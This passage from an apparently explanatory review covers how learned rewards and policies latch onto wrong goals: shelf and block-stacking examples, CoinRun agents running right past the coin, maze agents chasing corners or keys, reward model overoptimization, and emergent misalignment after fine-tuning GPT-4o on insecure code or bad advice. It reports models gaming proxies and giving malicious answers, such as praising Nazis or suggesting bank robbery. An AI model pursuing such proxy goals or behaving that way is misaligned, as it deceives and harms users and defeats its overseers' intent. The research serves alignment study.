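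They illustrate this with a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot spends more time near the lowest shelf. Suppose 90% of the success pictures show the high shelf and 10% the low one, and the robot has been at the low shelf nine times as often as at the high one. The method will then estimate that the high shelf is 81 times as likely to count as success, although the person is happy with either shelf and uses the high one more because it is easier to reach. The sampling assumption distorts the goal, and a thousand more pictures from the same person would increase the robot's confidence in that distorted goal.

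Their alternative is to assume the worst about where the person spends time. The best policy then tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest, so it will still succeed if a few turn out to be mislabeled. The drawback is that the agent may visit both shelves when one would be enough.

### Changes that should not matter

A designer can list changes that might leave the goal intact and have the learner query which ones do, rather than hope the examples vary in the right ways. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* to teach an agent to arrange shapes from a single demonstration.

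After the demonstration, the agent assumes that the exact relationship between every pair of objects is part of the goal. It then considers a simpler goal that either ignores one pair, allows the two objects to be rotated around each other, or allows the distance between them to change. The agent retrains its reward on altered versions of the scenes it has seen, then looks for an arrangement that scores high under the new reward and low under the old one. It builds that arrangement and asks the person whether it is acceptable. If so, the agent keeps the simpler goal. Otherwise, it returns to the previous one.

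Each question creates an example that helps distinguish between possible rewards. Three objects form three pairs, and each pair can be irrelevant or can matter in one of four ways, depending on which changes are harmless. That makes 125 combinations, which seven ideal yes-or-no answers could tell apart. The method learned usable rewards within 30 questions, including in a small trial with three people. The reward learned from the demonstration alone and a version of the method that asked about random arrangements both failed in new layouts.

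The agent could ask only about changes the researchers had listed, such as rotation and distance. It could not have discovered that color was irrelevant, for example, unless they had added color to the list. The agent also has to be able to build the arrangements it asks about, which is easy with shapes on a screen but could be difficult with a robot in a kitchen.

### Recognizing the expert by the scenery

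In adversarial imitation, the examples are recordings of an expert doing the task. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's recordings from the agent's attempts, and the agent earns reward for attempts that look like the expert's. The method resembles VICE, except that the examples show the whole task instead of just the result.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that the discriminator can identify the expert by features irrelevant to the task. They recorded 100 demonstrations of people lifting a red block with a simulated robot arm. Ordinary adversarial imitation with some improvements worked well. When the researchers added a blue and a green block to the table, the agent's reward fell from about 165 to about 30, out of a maximum of 200. The discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in each demonstration,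 so it could tell the expert's recordings from the agent's attempts by the first frame, whatever the agent did with the red block.

To check this, they recorded 25 more demonstrations in the same way. The discriminator scored the original 100 demonstrations close to 1 but classified the new ones as attempts by the agent. The agent also learned much better when it started practice from the block positions in the demonstrations, since the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert.

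The demonstrations were fairly diverse in the feature that caused the problem, because the extra blocks started in a different place each time. No single position could identify the expert, but "one of these 100 layouts" still could. An ideal learner would consider that hypothesis implausible, like the list of three dog pictures, but the discriminator's training strongly favored it. Early in training, the discriminator can tell the expert from the agent by whether the block goes up. As the agent improves, that difference disappears and only surface features such as the layout distinguish the two, so the agent's reward depends increasingly on those features.

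Generic methods of preventing overfitting can't solve this, because the discriminator has to see where the blocks are to judge whether the red one has moved. The researchers instead showed the discriminator the first ten frames of both kinds of recording. No progress had been made on the task by then, so whatever distinguishes those frames must be irrelevant to it. If the discriminator did better than chance on them, training pushed it to unlearn the difference. With this change, the reward in the cluttered scene rose to about 180. That result also depended on randomly altering the brightness, cropping and rotation of the pictures. Without those alterations, the reward was only about 10.

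A simpler method, passing the discriminator's images through a network with random, untrained weights, also helped somewhat by making the scenery harder to exploit. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise found that an untrained image-processing network worked at least as well as a trained one. A learner that can't represent every detail has fewer details to copy, although it may also miss some that matter.

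*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same failure and applies the idea behind invariant risk minimization to the discriminator, so that it favors features with a stable link to the expert. The designer then doesn't have to find frames in which only irrelevant features differ, but the theory of invariant risk minimization gives reason to doubt how well this will work when there are many surface features.

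### Rewards learned from rankings

People can often say which of two attempts is better even when they can't demonstrate the task or photograph the result. A preference reward model learns from such comparisons. It usually assigns each attempt a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the reward function's scores to make the recorded choices between pairs of attempts as probable as possible. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward function can fit the choices by rewarding any feature that tends to be present in the better attempt.

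Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, tested such a model in 2020 on simple video games that generate new levels automatically. They recorded agents of varying skill on 2,000 levels of each of four games, and set aside 500 of these recordings for testing. They trained the reward model on between 9 and 1,000 of the remaining recordings, using labels that showed only which recordings had earned more points. They expected that training on more recordings would help the model generalize to unseen levels.

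The model could often tell which of two clips came from the better recording. But its scores sometimes correlated strongly and negatively with the true rewards, and agents trained on them did very badly in early trials. When the team plotted the scores over time, they were low near the start of each recording and rose later. The model seemed to have learned to give later moments higher scores. In many games, an agent that survives longer also scores more, so elapsed time could be a shared feature that fits most rankings but is still the wrong one to learn. Elapsed time would be useless in a game like Fruitbot, where the player has to collect fruit and avoid other food.

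The project was unfinished, and the team could not rule out a mistake in their code. They also didn't know how the model could recognize a late moment in a level it had never seen, though they suspected it used the backgrounds. The model did much better when they gave it the true reward for each short clip instead of a ranking of whole recordings. A ranking of two long recordings gives one piece of information about thousands of frames, so many features could explain it.

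Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied this more systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In several simulated robot tasks, reward models predicted held-out preferences with very little error, but policies trained on those rewards performed poorly. Features that correlated with the preferences without causing them made the problem worse, as did mistakes in the preferences and information missing from the model's inputs. The policies moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. Held-out comparisons come from the same kinds of behavior as the training comparisons, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

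### Many comparisons on few prompts

Developers of language models often collect several answers to the same prompt and have a person rank them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to train an early version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers give 36.

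When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on the same answer up to eight times. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single example. This also saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

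The 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons would. If the person's ranking is consistent, the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28. The pairs also reuse the same nine answers, so one coincidence can appear in many pairs. Suppose four of the answers are correct, and they all happen to be longer than the five wrong ones. Then 20 of the 36 pairs set a longer, correct answer against a shorter, wrong one. A learner that treats the pairs as independent counts this one coincidence, from a single question, as 20 pieces of evidence that longer answers are better.

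A dataset of 1,000 prompts with 36 comparisons each has as many comparisons as one of 36,000 prompts with one comparison each, but it shows the reward model how people judge answers to only 1,000 questions. The model can rank those answers well by learning facts about each question, such as which names appear in the good answers, without learning what makes answers good in general. Processing each prompt's comparisons together keeps the model from training on the same answers too many times, but it doesn't add any questions.

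Even so, the number of comparisons has a large effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. It labeled comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the large one rated them. At first both scores rose. With stronger selection, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score leveled off and then fell. When the method was to draw many answers and keep the best one, the large model's score followed

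R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). If better data halved β and left α alone, engineers could therefore select for twice as long a distance before doing harm, and the best result would be twice as good.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher peaks and less decline afterwards, and larger models generally benefited more. The experiment varied the number of comparisons but not the variety of prompts. The preferences came from a neural network standing in for a person. It was similar to the reward models, which may have made its preferences easier for them to learn than a real person's.

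### Newer reward models under changes of wording and scene

These language-model results are from 2022. Today's reward models start from far more capable networks and learn from far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes reward models trained on 26 million comparisons and attributes their strong results to the careful selection as well as the quantity of the data.

Reward models can still depend on surface features. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the questions and answers in a standard test of reward models in ways that kept the meaning, or at least should not have changed which answer was better. The accuracy of leading models dropped substantially, and on some changes it fell below chance. Their high scores on the original test had depended partly on how its items were worded. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, and cut the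 drop in accuracy by about half on one difficult part of the test. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also produced better answers.

This remedy is much like the one for rearranging shapes. Someone specifies a change that shouldn't matter, and training makes the reward insensitive to it. Paraphrases are easier to produce in bulk than new kitchens, but the method still covers only the changes someone thought of.

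For robots, engineers can now ask a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, whether a video shows the task completed. Such a model can already recognize objects such as a tray. *RoboReward* (2026) tested open and commercial models on recordings from many robots and tasks, and found that none did well across all of them. Large collections of robot recordings also contain mostly successes, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. The researchers therefore turned successes into near misses, without new recordings, by pairing a video with an instruction for a slightly different task or cutting it off before the robot had finished.

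Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on this data, judged short tasks better than much larger general-purpose models did. A real robot also learned better from the 8-billion-parameter model's rewards than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, but it learned best from rewards given by people.

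## Game and maze agents trained on too few kinds of situation

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Video games are useful for studying this because the reward can come directly from the game's score, without a reward model that could introduce errors. If an agent still pursues the wrong goal, the cause must be the situations in which it earned its reward, or its own inductive bias.

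### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it from the pixels on the screen. The agents practiced for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

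The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This happened consistently across ten random seeds (different random starting points for training). The agents had learned to move right, which in training earned the same reward as going to the coin. Training was ambiguous between the two goals, in Friedl and colleagues' terms.

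The rate at which such an agent misses the coin is hard to interpret, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it, so the small difference could just mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

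To estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would hit an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this predicted, even when the coin had never moved in training. The agents may therefore have had a slight tendency to move toward the coin.

An agent that falls into a pit also misses the coin, so the researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that missed the coin and reached the end. They also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ:

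p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d for reacting to what is in view

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. An agent that earns little reward counts as pursuing a wrong goal if its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second. Otherwise, it has merely failed.

Different parts of the agent's network may have learned different wrong goals. Further tests suggested that the output that chose actions had learned to move right, while the output that predicted future reward had learned to associate the end of the level with high reward.

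### More levels made the agents more skillful

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs to train on before its skill carries over to new ones. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. They ran the experiment five times.

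Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent with an unlimited supply of training levels did best on new ones. A deeper network did better on new levels for every size of training set, but it still needed many training levels.

The new levels also had the coin at the far right, so an agent that had learned to run right would have scored as well as one that had learned to look for coins. Cobbe and colleagues measured whether agents could reach the coin, and their test could not show which goal an agent had learned.

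An agent trained on 100 levels may copy, memorizing moves that work in those levels and then dying in the first unfamiliar one. With 100,000 levels, memorizing moves no longer works well, and the agent learns to handle almost any obstacle. Langosco and colleagues list this kind of diversity as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent needs general skills before it can competently pursue a wrong goal in a new environment. In CoinRun, agents trained on more levels stopped copying moves but learned to pursue a feature that the levels shared instead of the intended goal.

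Varying the obstacles kept the agents from relying on a memorized sequence of jumps, but it could not teach them to "go to the coin" rather than "go right", because the coin was always on the right. Since touching the coin ended the level, the agents also never learned that reaching the far end without it earned no reward.

Cobbe and colleagues made CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game with several coins scattered across each level. Agents sometimes had to retrace their steps, so running right was not enough. The agents still overfitted when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. Varying where the coins are makes running right a less useful goal, but the agent still needs many levels to become skillful.

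### A few moved coins

Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin moved in a small share of levels, to see how much variation in its position would be enough. The first version of their paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports results for shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, and the later version goes up to 20%. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

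An ideal learner choosing between only these two goals would need just one level that distinguishes them, while 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000. Reinforcement learning needs more because it responds to how much reward the agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose the coin has moved in 2% of levels and an agent that always runs right hits half of those coins by accident. The agent then loses only 1% of the available reward, which leaves training little to correct and makes 2% a surprisingly small share.

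Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with training coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could still find coins anywhere in the level.

A similar experiment in a maze was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the game.

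In another maze, agents learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

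### Color or shape

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, one of the two possible goals was a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze, so its position couldn't serve as a goal. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It favored color over shape, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem also favored color, almost always choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

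Brown and Young tested this kind of choice on a much larger scale, and in their mazes shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. They used 12 training objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents also saw a second, worthless object in the maze during some of their training. Each stage lasted three million time steps, and every game took place in a new maze.

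The test added the color green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, every agent played 100 games in mazes containing both objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first, if any.

Brown and Young first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. They gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent chooses each one, by the same formula that preference reward models use for people's choices. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When they left out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the object chosen more often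 in 89.73% of the remaining test pairs.

This figure is high, given that training rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time and did nothing to make their other choices consistent. The agents' goals could still have been simple, since an agent that went to anything red and ignored everything else would also be consistent.

Crosses attracted the agents more than any other feature did, and black attracted them least, probably because the walls were also black. The agents preferred shape to color only on average. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The preference for yellow over the diagonal line may have a similar explanation. The two groups also used different networks, which could have changed which features were easy to learn.

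### What remains of an earlier goal

Agents kept much of their first goal after a second stage of training on a different goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. Agents trained on more features went on to pursue more kinds of object.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage interfered with the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists have found the same effect in animals and call it blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

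Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. The model does not simulate the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network. It represents the agent by ten numbers w, one for each color and shape, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's color and shape, and S is a table of numbers for how easily the agent learns each feature and how learning one affects another. If the object is alone in a maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v).

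Simulated training changes w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the object or not, and τ sets how much the entropy counts. The size of each change is proportional to 1 − τv, so w stops changing when v, the value of the goal object, reaches 1/τ.

The model becomes simple if learning one feature has no effect on the others. An object's value is then the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Each stage of training raises the value of feature i by

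(1/τ − v) × kᵢ / (k_color + k_shape)

where v is the value of the goal object before the stage begins, and k is how easily the agent learns each feature. In the fitted model, 1/τ is about 1.43, and k is 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. Starting from zero, these numbers give the following values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
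| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the third row, red already has a value of 0.81 when the second stage begins, so training on the red cross can add only 0.62 more, and part of that goes to red. The cross ends up with less than half the value it has in the second row. The last two rows also differ from each other, although only the order of their two goals has changed. Brown and Young found such order effects in the real agents when the goals shared a feature.

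An ideal learner shown both goals might also conclude that only the color red mattered, and would then stop valuing the diamond. The model still values it because the second stage contains no diamonds, so training there never lowers their value. Adding an unrewarded diamond to the second stage for contrast would make training lower the diamond's value as well as raise the cross's.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Its error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.20 for a version that considered only the last stage of training. A version that included both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order had a real effect but explained little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the agents trained in two stages fairly well.

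Adding up the values of color and shape can't represent an agent that wants red crosses but has no interest in other red objects or other crosses, though, which would be a form of copying. When Brown and Young instead gave each agent a separate score for every object, the lowest possible error fell from 0.12 to 0.09. Some of this improvement may come from fitting noise with more numbers, but some could reflect a preference for particular combinations of color and shape.

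The researchers used one type of network and one training method, with a single random seed for each agent. The results are therefore better evidence of general patterns than of what any particular agent would do if retrained.

### Finding the rare levels that matter

Moving the coin works if the designer already suspects that agents are learning to run right. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training methods that look for such levels without anyone naming the wrong goal first. They use regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. For a policy π and a level θ,

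regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′.

Suppose an agent always runs to the corner of a maze. Its regret, the difference between the best policy's reward and its own, is zero when the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, the best policy might earn 0.9 while this agent earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9. If only 1% of training levels have the cheese elsewhere, the agent's average regret is 0.009, and ordinary training may never correct the behavior. But a program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing these levels until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

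Selecting levels with low scores would be less reliable. If a level's cheese is behind solid walls, no agent can earn anything, so the score is always low but the regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two results about this difference, for rewards between 0 and 1. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no more than ε, then one of the acceptable policies pursues the wrong goal perfectly. If training instead minimizes the worst regret on any mixture of levels, to within ε, the policy will be within ε of the best on every mixture. Like Friedl and colleagues' proof, the first result shows only that the wrong goal is possible. The second assumes that the program selecting the levels can find the worst ones.

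The researchers trained agents in three mazes, where they had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or use keys to open chests. In some levels, going for the corner, the dish or the keys meant losing the real reward, and the share of these distinguishing levels varied from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only when this share reached about 10% in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Below these shares, they scored well on ordinary levels but still went for the corner, the dish or the keys in the distinguishing ones.

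One regret-based method stored the levels with the highest regret and replayed them. Another also made small random changes to the stored levels and kept any new ones with high regret. In the corner maze, every version of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. The best version, which could edit levels and was given the highest possible score on each, did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

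Regret is harder to calculate when nobody knows the best possible score. The researchers' more realistic estimate replaced it with the highest score an agent had achieved on the level. This failed in the chest maze, where an agent that wasted time on keys was unlikely to get a high score by chance. Suppose the best possible score is 0.9, the agent usually gets 0.3, and its best attempt so far is 0.35. The true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is 0.05, so the program skips a level it should replay. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

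Replaying levels can't help if none of them distinguishes the goals. In that case, the editing method could still prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but it needed a correct reward for the levels it created. A game provides this reward automatically, but a robot's owner who wanted to try new arrangements of cups and trays would have to judge the results or rely on a success classifier.

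### Does the simpler goal win by default?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a wrong goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. It may be easier because it is simpler or provides reward more often. In the 2021 version of their paper, they add that the intended reward may be hard to predict without the wrong goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them desires for food, friendship and love. These desires were easier to pursue and usually had the same effect in the environment where people evolved.

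"Move right" fits this account well, because the agent only has to keep pressing in one direction. The maze fits less clearly. The agent has to get past walls to reach either the corner or the cheese, and the corner is easier only in that the agent doesn't have to locate it each time. The reasoning also risks becoming circular if researchers decide which goal was simpler after seeing which one the agent learned.

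Brown and Young's model avoids this problem because it uses some agents to estimate how easy each feature is to learn, then predicts the behavior of others. But the features it rates as easier to learn aren't always clearly simpler. A cross isn't obviously simpler than a ring, and black was probably hard to learn because of the walls, not because the color is complicated. An agent's earlier learning also affects what it learns next. The feature an agent ends up following is therefore better described as easier for that agent to learn, given its environment and earlier training, than as simpler. But that description is much harder to use for prediction without running experiments first.

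The number of distinguishing levels an agent needs roughly indicates how strongly it prefers the easier goal. Agents in the dish maze needed a tenth as many as agents in the corner maze, perhaps because a dish is no easier to recognize than cheese. But in CoinRun the preferred goal was about position, as in the corner maze, and distinguishing levels made a large difference when they were 2% of the total. The games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the explanation is right. Longer training helped slightly in the dish maze, so some of the failures may have come from stopping too early.

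It is unclear whether larger networks would do better. Koch and colleagues suggest that they might when the intended reward is hard to predict, because they could model it directly. But some of the small transformers trained on regression needed more varied tasks as their size increased. A more capable agent could also learn goals that these game players can't, such as working out what the grader will reward.

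## Language models fine-tuned on examples of conduct

Fine-tuning a large language model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike the game agents, the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about good and bad behavior. Even a narrow set of examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad conduct that appears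 after fine-tuning on narrow examples of it.

How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was about 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on control datasets. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. In another control, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user had requested it for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. This model also passed their tests.

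Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with more closely matched controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme.

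### Distinct examples against repetition

Betley and colleagues tested whether repetition could replace distinct examples. They trained some models on 2,000 of the insecure-code examples for 3 passes and others on only 500 for 12 passes, which took as many training steps as one pass through all 6,000. The models trained on 500 examples gave far fewer misaligned answers. They had just as much practice at writing insecure code, so practice alone didn't produce the broad change.

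This result resembles that of the small transformers, which needed enough different tasks before they stopped memorizing and learned a general rule. The general rule the language models learned, however, was an unwanted one. The experiment also doesn't separate number from diversity, since 6,000 coding tasks will usually be more varied than 500.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that far fewer examples can be enough. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples (295) had about the same effect after a single pass. A random 1% (59) had little effect, but with 16 examples per training step, the model trained for only four steps, compared with about 370 for the full set.

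The researchers estimated the influence of each example. Roughly, an example is influential if training on it changes the model's weights in the same direction as training on misaligned answers to the test questions would. They then trained on small selections of examples, repeating them to match the number of training steps in the full run. The most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% produced barely any.

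Training on 59 well-chosen examples, each repeated about a hundred times, had much of the same effect as training on 5,900, but 500 pieces of insecure code repeated 12 times had far less effect than 6,000. The experiments used different models and kinds of data, and career advice is closer to the test questions than code is. Still, the results suggest that no fixed number of examples makes a model start to generalize. An example that points clearly to a concept the model already has can contribute more to generalization than many that don't.

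Nobody knows exactly what makes an example influential. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these properties worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The scores worked best for the model that produced them.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

"Give bad medical advice" and "behave badly" fit a set of bad medical answers equally well. An ideal learner that followed the size principle would favor the narrower goal, because under the broader one it would be a coincidence that all the questions are medical. But fine-tuning usually trains a model only to predict the answers, so the training loss doesn't penalize the broader goal for that coincidence. Which goal the model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

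Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied this bias by comparing a broadly misaligned model with one that behaved badly only on medical questions, which was difficult to make. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, their model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. Adding good advice from other fields didn't produce a narrow model. Misalignment still spread when a sixth of the data was bad, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to stop this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

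They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere. Training minimized

L(bad medical answers) + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

where L is the usual prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next word differ, and here the researchers calculated it on questions from other fields. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

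The team then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data well with only a small change to the weights. To measure this, they scaled the learned change up and down and recorded the prediction error on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower error, and did so with a smaller change. For stability, they replaced the learned weights x with

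x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much noise there is. As ε increased, the narrow solution got worse faster. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model also turned into a broadly misaligned one.

The comparison of errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty pulled the narrow model away from the best fit to the medical data and so was likely to make it less accurate. The return to broad misalignment is more informative, because it shows where training leads once the penalty is removed.

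A model that misbehaves on every subject can fit medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. One possible reason is that the second model has to distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose it predicts the bad answer with certainty on 99 medical questions out of 100, but misclassifies the last as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its prediction error, the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, is 0.069. A model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on every subject has a lower error of 0.051.

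This differs from the regression experiments, where memorizing fitted the training data better and a model trained for long enough could end up doing it. Here the broad solution is simpler and fits better, so further training does not push the model toward a narrower one.

Fine-tuning on very few distinct examples can also produce narrow misalignment. Soligo and colleagues got this result by repeating about four examples when they allowed the weights to change in only one way (a rank-1 adapter), and between 15 and 25 when they allowed more complex changes (rank 32). But these models did not specialize well, since they gave bad medical advice much less often and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

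The broad solution is probably efficient because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, using a method they had fitted to pretraining data, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment, including one that was most active on text about toxic characters. Strengthening that feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

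When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, as models trained on written examples had. Because a reward contains far less information than a written answer, they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives much the same explanation for why training produces broad misalignment so easily.

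### How far it spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether the model simply takes on an evil character. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training questions. The further a test question was from the training questions by this measure, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation, but the relationship held across many layers. Telling a model in the prompt to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

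Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in different formats. In one version, they presented a piece of bad medical advice as the output of a Python function. On average, the same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice.

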